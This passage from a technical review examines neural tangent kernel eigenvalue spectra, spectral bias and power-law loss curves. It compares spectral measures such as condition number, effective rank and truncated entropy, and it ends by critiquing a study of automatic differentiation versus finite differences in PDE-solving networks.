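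Smoother activations give faster decay. The mth power of a ReLU becomes a delta function after m + 1 derivatives, so in one dimension the kth eigenvalue falls as k^(−(2m+2)). With d inputs the rate is k^(−(d+2m+1)/d), which for the ordinary ReLU is k^(−(d+3)/d). The decay with k is slower in high dimensions only because there are more modes at each frequency. As a function of frequency ω, the ReLU eigenvalues fall as ω^(−(d+3)), which is steeper when d is larger.

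For analytic activations such as tanh and sine, the eigenvalues decay exponentially. Zhang and colleagues compared activations by fitting a narrow peak, 1/(1 + 3600(x − 0.2)²), with 512 hidden units whose inner weights and biases lay between −1 and 1. ReLU gave the best least-squares fit. The second derivative of tanh did best among the analytic activations, and its eigenvalues also decayed more slowly than those of the other analytic activations. Drawing the weights of analytic features from a wider range makes the features steeper and slows the decay, although the fits got worse once the range was too wide for the number of units. Rescaling a ReLU's inner weight and bias together has no such effect, because changing the output weight can compensate.

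### How many modes a computer can use

Rounding makes the weakest modes unusable, so the decay rate limits how much of the spectrum a solver can exploit. A common rule discards eigenvalues of the Gram matrix below Mε times the largest, where ε is the machine precision, 2⁻²³ in single precision and 2⁻⁵² in double. For ReLU features in one dimension, mode k survives if k⁻⁴ is at least Mε. Resolving k modes takes at least k features, so k⁻⁴ must be at least kε, and k can be at most about ε^(−1/5). Adding more features does not raise this limit. In d dimensions, the same argument gives ε^(−1/(2d+3)) modes in each direction:

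| Number of inputs d | ReLU eigenvalues fall as k to the power | Usable modes per direction, single precision | Usable modes per direction, double precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | 24 | 1,351 |
| 2 | −2.5 | 10 | 172 |
| 3 | −2 | 6 | 55 |
| 10 | −1.3 | 2 | 5 |

These are order-of-magnitude estimates because the argument ignores constant factors. They apply only to solvers that form the Gram matrix. For a solver that decomposes A directly, the same rule gives about ε^(−1/3) modes in one dimension, or roughly 200 in single precision and 165,000 in double.

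Zhang and colleagues tested the limit by fitting arctan(25x), which rises steeply near zero. With 1,000 evenly spaced ReLUs in double precision, the mean squared error was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, the same as for hat functions. In single precision, the hat functions kept this accuracy, but the ReLUs' error rose to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, slightly higher than with only 100 ReLUs.

Moving the kinks towards the steep part of the target cut the single-precision error to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, because the leading modes then matched the target better. The condition number got slightly worse, which on its own would have suggested a larger error.

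A second experiment set the cut-off by hand. The target f(x) = cos(6πx) − sin(2πx) and its compressed versions f(3x) and f(9x) each consist of two waves, and each wave contributes 0.5 to the mean square. Because the eigenvalues equal 1/ω⁴, each cut-off sets a highest usable frequency. The table compares this frequency with the mean squared errors measured for 2,000 ReLUs. Frequencies are in radians per unit length.

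| Cut-off, relative to the largest eigenvalue | Highest frequency kept | Error for f(x), frequencies 6.3 and 19 | Error for f(3x), frequencies 19 and 57 | Error for f(9x), frequencies 57 and 170 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5.3 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.15 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 30 | 0.0009 | 0.54 | 1.04 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 167 | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.47 |

The error is tiny when both waves lie below the limit, close to 0.5 when only one does, and 1 or slightly more when neither does. The spectrum predicts training error very well here because the modes are nearly pure waves, so the target coefficients are known in advance. With hat functions, the error was at most 4 × 10⁻⁶ for all three targets at every cut-off.

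### Spectral bias

Gradient descent fits the same low frequencies first. Each mode of the residual shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, so for ReLU features in one dimension, a wave with three times the frequency takes 81 times as many steps to halve. Researchers call this tendency spectral bias.

It is less clear how much training the inner weights helps. Zhang and colleagues analyse a one-dimensional ReLU network of finite width that trains its output weights and its biases, which set the positions of the kinks. If the output weights stay bounded and the biases start evenly spaced, halving the error in mode k takes at least on the order of k steps, or k² steps if the network is very wide and its output weights vary little from one unit to the next. With fixed biases, the corresponding bound is k⁴ for a wide enough network. Because the bounds for trained biases are lower limits,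 they show that high frequencies remain slow but not whether moving the kinks speeds them up. Zhang and colleagues doubt that it helps much, because when the initial network cannot represent the fine detail, the gradient carries little information about where to move the kinks.

Wave-like modes also appear in deep networks. Combette, Venaille and Pustelnik (2025), in *A new initialisation to Control Gradients in Sinusoidal Neural network*, computed the NTK matrix of an eight-layer sine network on 500 evenly spaced points. Its leading eigenvectors resembled Fourier modes that oscillated faster as the eigenvalues got smaller.

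### Power-law loss curves

If the eigenvalues and the target coefficients both follow power laws, so does the loss. Suppose that λₖ = λ₁k^(−α) and that the squared target coefficients are k^(−β), with β greater than 1. Under gradient flow, the squared residual at time t is

L(t) = Σₖ k^(−β) exp(−2λ₁t k^(−α)).

The exponential is close to 0 for modes well below k* = (2λ₁t)^(1/α) and close to 1 for modes well above it. At time t, training has therefore fitted roughly the first k* modes and left the others almost untouched. The squared coefficients beyond k* add up to about k*^(1−β)/(β − 1), so

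L(t) ∝ t^(−(β−1)/α).

Replacing the sum by an integral gives the same exponent, with the constant Γ((β − 1)/α)/α in front of (2λ₁t)^(−(β−1)/α), where Γ is the gamma function.

For ReLU features in one dimension, α is 4. If the target is a step, equal to 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, its coefficients fall as 1/k, so β is 2 and the loss falls as t^(−1/4). Each tenfold reduction in the loss then multiplies the training time by 10,000. If the target is a ramp, equal to 0 for negative x and x for positive x, its coefficients fall as 1/k², so β is 4 and the loss falls as t^(−3/4). A tenfold reduction then multiplies the training time by about 22. The ramp is itself a ReLU, so a single feature could fit it exactly, but gradient descent still fits it slowly because the modes with small eigenvalues take a long time to learn.

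When the eigenvalues decay exponentially, the number of fitted modes grows only as the logarithm of the training time. If the step's coefficients still fall as 1/k, the loss falls as 1/ln t, so once training is well under way, halving the loss requires roughly squaring the number of steps. In any finite model, these curves end when training reaches the mode with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue. The remaining error then falls exponentially toward the part of the target that the features cannot produce.

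Power laws in the data and the target also appear in theories of how error on new data depends on the size of the dataset and model. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan, 2024) reviews solvable linear models in which the nontrivial exponents come from power laws in the covariance of the inputs and in the weights that define the target. Those exponents describe how the error changes as the number of examples or features grows, so they need not equal the exponent for training time.

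### High-dimensional random data

The eigenvalues typically decay steeply when the inputs have few dimensions and the training points are dense. Random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and their features overlap much less. The extreme case is an N × M matrix A, for N points and M features, whose entries are independent and random with mean 0 and variance 1. For large matrices with M at least N, the eigenvalues of AAᵀ/M follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which spreads them between (1 − √(N/M))² and (1 + √(N/M))². With four times as many features as points, they lie between 0.25 and 2.25, and the condition number is only 9. With equal numbers of features and points, the lower edge reaches zero.

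Benigni and Paquette (2025), in *Eigenvalue Distribution of the Neural Tangent Kernel in the Quadratic Scaling*, derive a law of this kind for the NTK matrix of a two-layer network at the start of training. The data entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the lengths of the data vectors concentrate around a common value. The inner weights are Gaussian, and the output weights are independent, bounded and centred on zero. The slope of the activation function must not change too abruptly, which excludes the ReLU. The width M grows in proportion to the input dimension d, and the number of training points N grows in proportion to dM. The network therefore has about as many parameters as training points, which is roughly the number it needs to fit the data exactly.

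The proof first shows that the slope σ′, applied to random data, behaves like a constant plus a linear function plus independent noise. It then treats each training point's gradient with respect to the inner weights as a random vector with dM components. For given weights, these vectors are independent across training points, and the NTK matrix essentially consists of their inner products. The spectrum is therefore that of a sample covariance matrix. The activation function and the output weights determine a fixed distribution, and the finite number of training points spreads it out as the Marchenko–Pastur law describes. Benigni and Paquette give the fixed distribution explicitly when all the squared output weights equal 1 or when σ′ is linear.

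The matrix from the output weights does not affect this bulk, because its rank is only of order √N. It matters much more when N, M and d all grow in proportion. In that case, as Benigni and Paquette recall from earlier work, the matrix from the inner weights acts much like a multiple of the identity, shifting the spectrum upwards and keeping nearly all the eigenvalues away from zero.

A law for the bulk gives the fraction of eigenvalues in each range. It doesn't locate the smallest eigenvalue or the few large ones outside the bulk, whose eigenvectors can account for much of the target vector's length. It also assumes unstructured data, but real images have a lot of structure, and the NTK spectra that Arora and colleagues measured on handwritten digits and small photographs decayed quickly.

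### Depth and the smallest eigenvalue

The smallest eigenvalue of G sets a minimum training speed for every target, so theorists have looked for lower bounds on it. But it is zero if the network has fewer parameters than training points. It is also at most half the squared distance between the output's gradients at any two training points, as we can see by applying G to the pattern that is +1 at one point, −1 at the other and 0 elsewhere. So two nearly identical inputs produce a tiny eigenvalue at any width.

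Terjék and González-Sánchez (2025), in *MLPs at the EOC*, bound the smallest eigenvalue from below for deep, infinitely wide, fully connected networks. "EOC" stands for edge of chaos, the scale of random weights at which signals and gradients neither die out nor blow up from layer to layer. The activation function must consist of two straight pieces that meet at zero, like the ReLU or the absolute value, and no two inputs may be parallel. (One-dimensional inputs are always parallel, so they need an extra constant coordinate.)

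For N inputs of unit length and a network of L layers, each diagonal entry of G equals L, and the other entries approach L/4 as L grows. For large L, G is therefore approximately 3L/4 times the identity plus L/4 times the matrix of all ones. The constant vector has an eigenvalue of about L(N + 3)/4, and the other N − 1 eigenvalues are about 3L/4. The condition number tends to 1 + N/3.

This spectrum is flat apart from one large eigenvalue, so very deep ReLU networks in this limit learn all the remaining patterns at the same speed, with no spectral bias among them. The kernel also no longer distinguishes similar inputs from dissimilar ones. This does not increase training error, but it leaves little basis for predictions at new points.

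Reaching this limit takes many layers. The error terms in the bound are small only if L is much larger than √N, which for 10,000 training points means well over 100 layers, and more if some inputs are nearly parallel. Networks with absolute-value activations approach the limit faster than ReLU networks. Terjék and González-Sánchez checked the trend on 32 random points on a sphere in 16 dimensions, averaging over 100 draws, and the condition number approached the predicted value of about 11.7. If the inputs differ in length, the bounds loosen by the square of the ratio of the longest to the shortest.

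Other work adjusts the initial weights to control how the spectrum changes with depth. Combette and colleagues calculate the factor by which each added layer of a sine network multiplies the squared gradients. This factor is about 1.2 for the standard initialisation and 1/3 for the PyTorch default, and they choose weights that make it exactly 1. In networks of width 256 on 200 points, the mean NTK eigenvalue grew exponentially with depth under the standard scheme and levelled off under the PyTorch default. Theory predicts linear growth when the factor is 1. The mean eigenvalue grew linearly under one of their two versions but appeared to level off under the one they recommend, which they attribute to the networks' finite size.

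The mean eigenvalue measures the scale of the spectrum but not its spread. Multiplying every eigenvalue by ten has no effect on training if the learning rate is divided by ten, so these results concern stability more than conditioning.

Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026), in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, consider smooth, bounded activation functions such as tanh and sine, and let the width go to infinity before the depth. At one critical setting of the weight and bias variances, the NTK matrix becomes exactly proportional to the matrix of correlations between the network's responses to different inputs. These correlations still depend on how similar the inputs are, so very similar inputs still produce small eigenvalues, whereas depth flattens the spectrum for the ReLU. At finite width, independent Gaussian weights add random deviations of order depth divided by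 width, and starting from orthogonal weight matrices removes this leading term.

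## What do condition number, effective rank and truncated entropy measure?

A kernel matrix has one eigenvalue per training point, which makes the full spectra of two networks awkward to compare. Researchers therefore reduce each spectrum to a single number. Work on training error uses several such numbers, and they often rank networks differently. Some depend mainly on the slowest mode, some on the fastest modes, and some on how many modes lie above a threshold. None of them takes the target coefficients into account.

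### The condition number and the mean eigenvalue

The condition number, λ₁/λ_min, comes from numerical linear algebra, where it measures how much a linear system can magnify small errors in the data. For gradient descent, it describes only the convergence of the slowest mode. It depends only on the largest and smallest eigenvalues, so a kernel with one slow mode can have the same condition number as a kernel with thousands of them.

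The condition number can also be hard to compute. Wang and colleagues have always found the NTK matrix of a PINN to be degenerate, meaning that some of its eigenvalues are practically zero. The condition number is then infinite, or a computer returns a large value for it that reflects only rounding error.

Wang and colleagues used the mean eigenvalue instead,

c = (λ₁ + … + λ_N)/N = tr(G)/N,

where the trace tr(G) is the sum of the diagonal entries of G. They called it the average convergence rate and used it to compare the two parts of a PINN's loss. The kernel matrix has one diagonal block for the boundary points and another for the points where the network must satisfy the equation. In a network with 100 hidden units for the one-dimensional Poisson equation, the eigenvalues of the equation block were much larger than those of the boundary block, so training reduced the error in the equation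 much faster than the error at the boundary.

Their remedy weights each part of the loss by the total trace divided by the trace of that part's block. If the blocks have traces of 900 and 100, the weights are 1.11 and 10, and both weighted traces become 1,000. The calculation needs only the diagonal of the matrix, so it takes little compute and can be repeated during training.

The mean eigenvalue c accurately describes the rate of convergence only at the start. If all the squared target coefficients are equal, the loss under gradient flow first falls at the rate 2c, then slows as the fast modes disappear. For the eigenvalues 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, c is about 0.28. At the constant rate 2c, less than 10⁻²⁴ of the loss would remain at time 100, but 24% actually remains. Assuming a constant rate never overestimates the remaining loss, because an average of decaying exponentials is never smaller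 than a single exponential with the average rate.

### Effective rank as an entropy

The best-known definition of effective rank comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli proposed it in *The Effective Rank* (2007) for problems that require finding the parameter values at which a matrix loses rank. Because the ordinary rank jumps between integers, a gradient-based search cannot minimise it, so they wanted a version that varies continuously.

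Their formula first divides each singular value by the sum of all of them, pₖ = σₖ/Σσⱼ. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

erank = exp(H), with H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

The entropy H measures how evenly the total is spread across the singular values. If n singular values are equal and the others are zero, H = ln n and the effective rank is n. If one singular value makes up nearly all of the total, the effective rank is close to 1. The effective rank never exceeds the ordinary rank, and multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant does not change it.

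One example is a 4 × 4 matrix of correlations among four variables arranged in a ring, with correlation ρ between neighbours and ρ² between opposite variables. The ordinary rank is 4 for any ρ strictly between −1 and 1. The effective rank is 4 at ρ = 0 and about 3.1 at ρ = 0.5, and it approaches 1 as the variables become perfectly correlated.

Roy and Vetterli interpret the effective rank as the average number of significant dimensions. Adapting a 1960 theorem, they take R independent random vectors of length M and multiply their components together in every combination. When R is large, only K of the product's Mᴿ coefficients matter, and the Rth root of K approaches the effective rank. This gives the effective rank a precise meaning in data compression, but the derivation does not involve gradient descent.

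In *Quantifying Training Difficulty and Accelerating Convergence in Neural Network-Based PDE Solvers*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) later used the same formula to study training, applying it to the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. They considered the mean eigenvalue a poor guide to how well these solvers perform. They argued that a useful measure should depend on the whole distribution of eigenvalues, because the largest eigenvalue limits the step size and the modes with the smallest eigenvalues do little to reduce the loss over a finite number of steps.

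To illustrate this, they solved several diagonal linear systems by gradient descent. The largest diagonal entry was always 256 and the smallest always 1, so every system had the same condition number. Over 100 steps, the loss fell faster when the entries in between were more evenly spread and the effective rank was higher. The condition number therefore misses how the intermediate entries affect the speed of training. The example doesn't show that entropy is the right replacement, since other measures also respond to those entries.

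Tovey, Krippendorf and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Phenomenological Understanding of Neural Networks*, used the entropy itself rather than its exponential. Their NTK entropy is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the kth eigenvalue of G divided by the trace, so it equals the logarithm of the effective rank of G. They computed the entropy and the trace before training to predict error on new data, not training error. A higher entropy was meant to indicate more diverse updates, and a larger trace was meant to indicate larger updates.

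In the networks studied, the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) was close to the largest eigenvalue, so a single mode accounted for most of it. With N data points, the entropy is at most ln N, so it can rise simply because the dataset is larger.

### Three quantities called effective rank

Xie, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Hard-Constraint PINNs*, give the name "effective rank" to a different formula, better known as the participation ratio:

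(Σλₖ)²/Σλₖ².

The participation ratio also equals n for n equal eigenvalues. Its denominator is the sum of the squared entries of G, so computing it doesn't require the eigenvalues. Xie and colleagues study networks whose output is multiplied by a function that vanishes at the boundary. Multiplying that function by a constant c multiplies every eigenvalue by c², which changes the trace but not the participation ratio or the condition number.

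*Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* (2022) uses a third version, the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. This ratio limits how many eigenvalues can be large. Each eigenvalue of at least λ₁/10 adds at least that much to the trace, so the number of such eigenvalues is at most ten times the ratio.

For an infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and unit-norm inputs, the paper bounds the ratio by about 2.3, whatever the number of training points N. So even with a million points, at most 23 eigenvalues reach a tenth of the largest. This happens because the kernel contains a constant term, the same for every pair of points. That term gives the pattern with equal values at all training points an eigenvalue that grows in proportion to N.

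These three formulas belong to one family, as Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, explains in a tutorial for psychologists. The family is

n_q = (Σ pₖ^q)^(1/(1−q)),

where a larger q gives more weight to the large eigenvalues. The limit q → 1 gives the entropy version, q = 2 gives the participation ratio, and q → ∞ gives the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue. For any spectrum, the entropy version is at least as large as the participation ratio, which is at least as large as the third. They all agree only when the nonzero eigenvalues are equal.

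The three versions can differ considerably. Del Giudice computed them for the correlations among 30 personality traits in a sample of more than 617,000 people, and got 17.5, 10.8 and 4.4. He recommends the entropy version for general use and considers the third too insensitive for most purposes, because it discards everything after the first eigenvalue. For gradient descent with a learning rate of 1/λ₁, however, the third version divided by N is the average fraction by which the first step shrinks the components of the residual.

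A single large eigenvalue can make the three effective ranks differ much more. In the limit of very deep ReLU networks that Terjék and González-Sánchez studied, one eigenvalue is proportional to (N + 3)/4 and all the others to 3/4, where N is the number of training points. For N = 10,000, the effective rank of this matrix is about 1,750, 16 or 4, depending on the formula.

The two formulas can rank a pair of matrices in opposite order. A matrix with eigenvalues (5, 5, 0, 0) has an effective rank of 2 under both the entropy formula and the participation ratio. For eigenvalues (7, 1, 1, 1), the entropy formula gives 2.56 and the participation ratio gives 1.92. Readers therefore need to know which formula each paper uses before comparing effective ranks across papers. From here on, "effective rank" means the entropy version.

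### Counting modes above a threshold

Two other measures count modes. In *ε-rank and the Staircase Phenomenon*, Yang, Zhao and Zhu (2025) treat the units of a network's last hidden layer as functions of the input. They form the Gram matrix of these functions and define the ε-rank as the number of its eigenvalues above a fixed tolerance ε. Setting ε to zero gives the ordinary rank.

An eigenvalue below ε means that some combination of the units, with weights of total length one, nearly cancels out over the whole domain. Such a combination adds little to the network unless its output weights are large. Yang and colleagues make this precise. Suppose that p of the n eigenvalues exceed ε, and that the squared output weights add up to at most C. Then p of the units, with new output weights, can reproduce the network's function with a squared error of at most

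C(p + 1)(n − p)²ε.

For 50 units, an ε-rank of 10, C = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁸, this error is at most 0.00018, so the network can do little more than a ten-unit network. The bound becomes uninformative when the output weights are large, as they often are with direct solvers.

The tolerance is absolute, so the ε-rank depends on scale. Multiplying every unit's output by 10 and dividing the output weights by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged but multiplies the Gram eigenvalues by 100. With ε = 0.005, the ε-rank of the spectrum (1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001) rises from 3 to 4.

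The effective cut-off number avoids this by using a relative threshold. Chen, Yang and colleagues define e(a) as the number of singular values that are at least a times the largest one, so multiplying the matrix by a constant does not change it. Direct solvers use the same form of truncation rule, so e(a) is also the number of modes that such a solver would keep.

### Truncated entropy

Chen, Yang and colleagues then combined the cut-off with the entropy. Truncated entropy uses only the e(a) singular values that survive the cut-off, rescales them to sum to one, and divides their entropy by its largest possible value:

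H(a) = −(1/ln e(a)) Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

Truncated entropy equals 1 when all the kept singular values are equal and approaches 0 when one of them dominates. It is undefined when only one value is kept, because the formula then divides by zero. It is meant to measure the effect of small singular values that remain after truncation, and the paper also proposes it as an indicator of how fast gradient descent reduces the loss.

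Truncated entropy is the entropy of the kept values (the logarithm of their effective rank) divided by the logarithm of their number. Keeping additional, very small values barely changes the entropy but increases the divisor, so the result falls. For example, the spectrum (1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001), with all four values kept, has an entropy of 0.360, and dividing by ln 4 gives 0.26. Adding and keeping four values of one millionth raises the divisor to ln 8, and the result falls to 0.17. With 96 such values instead of four, it falls to 0.08.

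The first four modes converge exactly as before. Suppose both cases have eight training points, so the four extra eigenvalues were previously zero. Raising them to one millionth lets gradient descent very slowly learn four modes that it could not learn before. No target becomes harder to fit, yet the truncated entropy falls by a third, while the effective rank stays at 1.43.

The choice of cut-off also matters. The next table compares this eight-value spectrum with a second one, which consists of 1, 0.05, 0.01, 0.001 and four zeros.

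| Relative cut-off | First spectrum: values kept | First spectrum: truncated entropy | Second spectrum: values kept | Second spectrum: truncated entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 2 | 0.44 | 2 | 0.28 |
| 0.003 | 3 | 0.32 | 3 | 0.22 |
| 0.0003 | 4 | 0.26 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 8 | 0.17 | 4 | 0.18 |

Every eigenvalue in the first spectrum is at least as large as its counterpart in the second, and the largest eigenvalues are equal. With the same target coefficients and a learning rate of 1, gradient descent on the first spectrum therefore never has a higher training error than on the second. Truncated entropy ranks the two spectra correctly at the first three cut-offs and incorrectly at the last.

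Chen, Yang and colleagues used cut-offs from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹³, depending on the matrix and the problem. For the NTK matrices, they placed the cut-off at roughly the position training had reached when it ended. A prediction made before training could not use that information.

### The measures side by side

The next table applies the measures to four spectra, treating each list as the eigenvalues of a kernel or Gram matrix:

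- steep: 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001
- steep with a tail: the same four values and four more of 10⁻⁶
- one slow mode: 1, 1, 1, 0.001
- one fast mode: 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1

| Measure | Steep | Steep with a tail | One slow mode | One fast mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Mean eigenvalue | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Trace (here also trace ÷ largest eigenvalue) | 1.11 | 1.11 | 3.00 | 1.30 |
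| Participation ratio | 1.22 | 1.22 | 3.00 | 1.64 |
| NTK entropy | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.10 | 0.79 |
| Effective rank | 1.43 | 1.43 | 3.01 | 2.21 |
| ε-rank, ε = 0.005 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Effective cut-off number, a = 10⁻⁷ | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Truncated entropy, a = 10⁻⁷ | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.57 |

The last two columns show a direct conflict. By the condition number, the spectrum with one fast mode is a hundred times better than the spectrum with one slow mode. By effective rank and truncated entropy, it is worse. To see which is right, suppose that the squared target coefficients are all equal and that gradient descent takes steps of size 1. The percentage of the initial loss that remains is then:

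| Steps | Steep | One slow mode | One fast mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.7% | 25.0% | 60.8% |
| 10 | 48.0% | 24.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 23.8% | 20.5% | less than 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 3.4% | 3.4% | less than 0.1% |

After one step, the order of the losses agrees with the effective rank. The spectrum with one slow mode has a lower loss than the spectrum with one fast mode because three of its four modes have already converged. From the sixth step on, the spectrum with one fast mode has the lower loss of the two. After 1,000 steps, the two spectra with a condition number of 1,000 have the same loss, although their effective ranks differ by a factor of two. In this example, effective rank is the better predictor of the loss early in training, and the condition number is better late in training.

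The measures also differ in how they respond to scale and in which eigenvalues affect them most:

| Measure | If every eigenvalue is ten times larger | Threshold | Most influential eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition number | No change | None | Only the smallest and the largest |
| Mean eigenvalue and trace | Ten times larger | None | The largest |
| Trace ÷ largest eigenvalue | No change | None | The largest |
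| Participation ratio | No change | None | The largest |
| Effective rank and NTK entropy | No change | None | The large ones, but less strongly |
| ε-rank | Can rise | Absolute | Those near the threshold |
| Effective cut-off number | No change | Relative | The largest and those near the cut-off |
| Truncated entropy | No change | Relative | The large ones, and the number of small ones kept |

Scale-independent measures are useful when the learning rate is adjusted to the largest eigenvalue. If two networks use the same fixed learning rate, the one with the larger eigenvalues trains faster as long as it remains stable, but these measures cannot show the difference.

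### Singular values or eigenvalues

All of these numbers also depend on whether the calculation uses the singular values of the feature matrix A or the eigenvalues of AAᵀ, which are their squares. Squaring makes a spectrum less even. If the steep spectrum lists the eigenvalues of AAᵀ, the singular values of A are 1, 0.32, 0.1 and 0.03. The same formulas then give these results:

| Measure | Eigenvalues of AAᵀ | Singular values of A |
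|---|---|---|
| Condition number | 1,000 | 32 |
| Participation ratio | 1.22 | 1.89 |
| Effective rank | 1.43 | 2.35 |
| Truncated entropy, all four values kept | 0.26 | 0.62 |

A relative cut-off changes too: 10⁻¹² for singular values corresponds to 10⁻²⁴ for eigenvalues.

The eigenvalues are the natural choice for gradient descent, and the singular values for a direct solver. Chen, Yang and colleagues accordingly use the singular values of A for random-feature models and the eigenvalues of G for networks that train every layer, so their truncated entropies for the two kinds of model are on different scales.

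In the diagonal systems of Chen, Zhou and colleagues, the effective rank describes entries from 1 to 256. The speed of gradient descent on the squared error depends on the squares of these entries, so the speeds range from 1 to 65,536.

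## Does truncated entropy explain why exact derivatives train better than finite differences?

Chen, Yang and colleagues introduced truncated entropy to explain why their networks for solving differential equations reached a lower training error with exact derivatives than with estimates from nearby points. Their study appeared as a preprint in May 2024 and in the *Journal of Scientific Computing* in June 2025. They conclude that truncated entropy reliably measures both the residual of random-feature models and the training speed of networks that train every layer. Their measurements agree with this claim in eight of nine comparisons, but their argument for it has gaps, and rounding error explains much of the pattern more simply.

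### Automatic differentiation and finite differences

Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to every operation in a program, so its only error is rounding. For the feature σ(wx + b), it returns the second derivative w²σ″(wx + b). A finite difference instead estimates a derivative from the function's values at neighbouring points. The usual three-point formula is

u″(x) ≈ [u(x + h) − 2u(x) + u(x − h)]/h²,

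where h is the distance between points. For smooth functions, the error of this formula shrinks in proportion to h² until rounding takes over.

In a random-feature model, each method produces its own feature matrix:

A_AD = A₂D₂ and A_FD = C₂A₀.

A₀ holds the undifferentiated features σ(wⱼxᵢ + bⱼ), and A₂ holds the values σ″(wⱼxᵢ + bⱼ). D₂ is a diagonal matrix of the squared weights wⱼ². C₂ applies the three-point formula, with −2/h² on its diagonal and 1/h² on either side.

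The main test problem is the Poisson equation u″ = f on the interval from −1 to 1, with exact solution sin(πx). The N sample points are 2/N apart. The features are sines whose weights and biases are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the arithmetic is in double precision.

Chen, Yang and colleagues compare exact derivatives and finite differences after the same number of training steps, not the same training time. The two methods took almost the same time to train for equations with second derivatives, but finite differences were noticeably faster for a fourth-order equation.

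### Two propositions about the singular values

In the matrices that Chen, Yang and colleagues plotted, the large singular values were almost equal for the two methods, and the small ones were larger for finite differences. This held for sine and tanh features, in one and two dimensions, and with up to 2,000 features and points.

Proposition 1 concerns the largest singular value. With A_AD = A_FD + h²E, where the matrix E contains the finite-difference errors, the largest eigenvalues of A_ADᵀA_AD and A_FDᵀA_FD differ by an amount proportional to h². By Weyl's inequality, no singular value can change by more than h² times the largest singular value of E. A change of that size is negligible for a large singular value, but it can make a tiny one many times larger.

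Proposition 2 concerns the smallest singular value. It states that σ_min(A_FD) ≥ σ_min(A_AD) if

σ_min(A₀)/σ_min(A₂) ≥ 1/(λ_min(C₂) λ_min(D₂⁻¹)).

The left side compares the features with their second derivatives. It is exactly 1 for sine features, because the second derivative of sin is −sin, and Chen, Yang and colleagues assume it is close to 1 for other smooth activations. On the right, the smallest eigenvalue of C₂ has an absolute value of about π²/4, or 2.5, on this interval. The smallest entry of D₂⁻¹ is the reciprocal of the largest squared weight, so it is at least 1 when all the weights lie between −1 and 1. The condition therefore holds in the main test.

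The condition can fail for wider weights. The journal version allows weights between −R and R for any R but still assumes that the smallest entry of D₂⁻¹ is above 1. With weights up to 3, that entry is about 1/9 and the right side is about 3.6, so the condition fails for sine features.

### Rounding error in the small singular values

Proposition 2 also depends on the first and last rows of C₂. Each of these rows omits one of the three points in the difference formula, so it does not approximate a second derivative. With 100 sample points, the two rows would give A_FD singular values hundreds of times larger than any in A_AD. In the plots, the large singular values of the two matrices nearly agree, so the experiments presumably used all three points in every row.

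For sine features, the full three-point formula has a simple exact form. It returns the true second derivative multiplied by

[sin(wh/2)/(wh/2)]².

Each column of A_FD is therefore the matching column of A_AD times a constant. For h = 0.02 and weights between −1 and 1, the constant lies between 0.99997 and 1. In exact arithmetic, no singular value of A_FD would be larger than its counterpart in A_AD, or more than 0.003% smaller. The two spectra would be indistinguishable on a plot, so rounding must be what makes the small singular values of A_FD larger.

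A rough estimate shows that rounding errors are large enough to affect the truncated entropy. With 1,000 points, h is 0.002, so dividing by h² multiplies errors by 250,000. Rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ in the features become errors of about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ in the entries of A_FD. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of random errors this size has singular values up to about 1.6 × 10⁻⁹. The largest singular value of A_FD is about 200, so the noise reaches about 8 × 10⁻¹² of that value, and most of its singular values exceed a relative cut-off of 10⁻¹². Automatic differentiation does not divide by h², so its noise stays near 10⁻¹⁶.

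The noise in A_FD, relative to the largest singular value, grows as N^(3/2) when the numbers of points and features increase together. This fits one of the main results of Chen, Yang and colleagues, who found that truncated entropy fell and training error rose as they enlarged the model in this way.

### Four ranges of truncation

Chen, Yang and colleagues varied P, the number of singular values the solver kept, to see how the small singular values affect training error. They divided the results into four cases. K is the last position at which the two spectra still agree.

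| Case | Singular values kept | Training error |
|---|---|---|
| I | Fewer than K | Similar for both methods |
| II | From K up to the cut-off at 10⁻¹² | Lower with automatic differentiation |
| III and IV | Beyond the cut-off | Rises as the solver keeps more values |

They explain the cases with the bound

‖Aa − f‖² ≤ ‖Ãa − f‖² + ε‖a‖,

where Ã is the truncated matrix and ε is the sum of the squares of the discarded singular values. In Case I, ε is nearly the same for both methods. In Case II, it is larger for finite differences. In Cases III and IV, rounding errors in the solver dominate.

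But in exact arithmetic, the discarded singular values have no direct effect on the truncated fit. Its weight vector a has no component along the discarded directions, so (A − Ã)a is zero.

Rounding error is another possible explanation for Case II. Under automatic differentiation, the next mode beyond K is another smooth pattern, which can fit a large share of the remaining residual when the target is smooth. Under finite differences, that mode is mostly noise, and keeping it barely reduces the error because a random direction among N points captures on average only 1/N of the remaining squared residual.

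### The nine comparisons

Chen, Yang and colleagues report truncated entropies for nine pairs of models. The models in the first four rows of the table train only the output weights, so their entropies describe the singular values of A. The networks in the other five rows train every layer, and their entropies describe the eigenvalues of G. The biharmonic equation sets the fourth derivative of the solution equal to a given function, and the Allen–Cahn equation is nonlinear.

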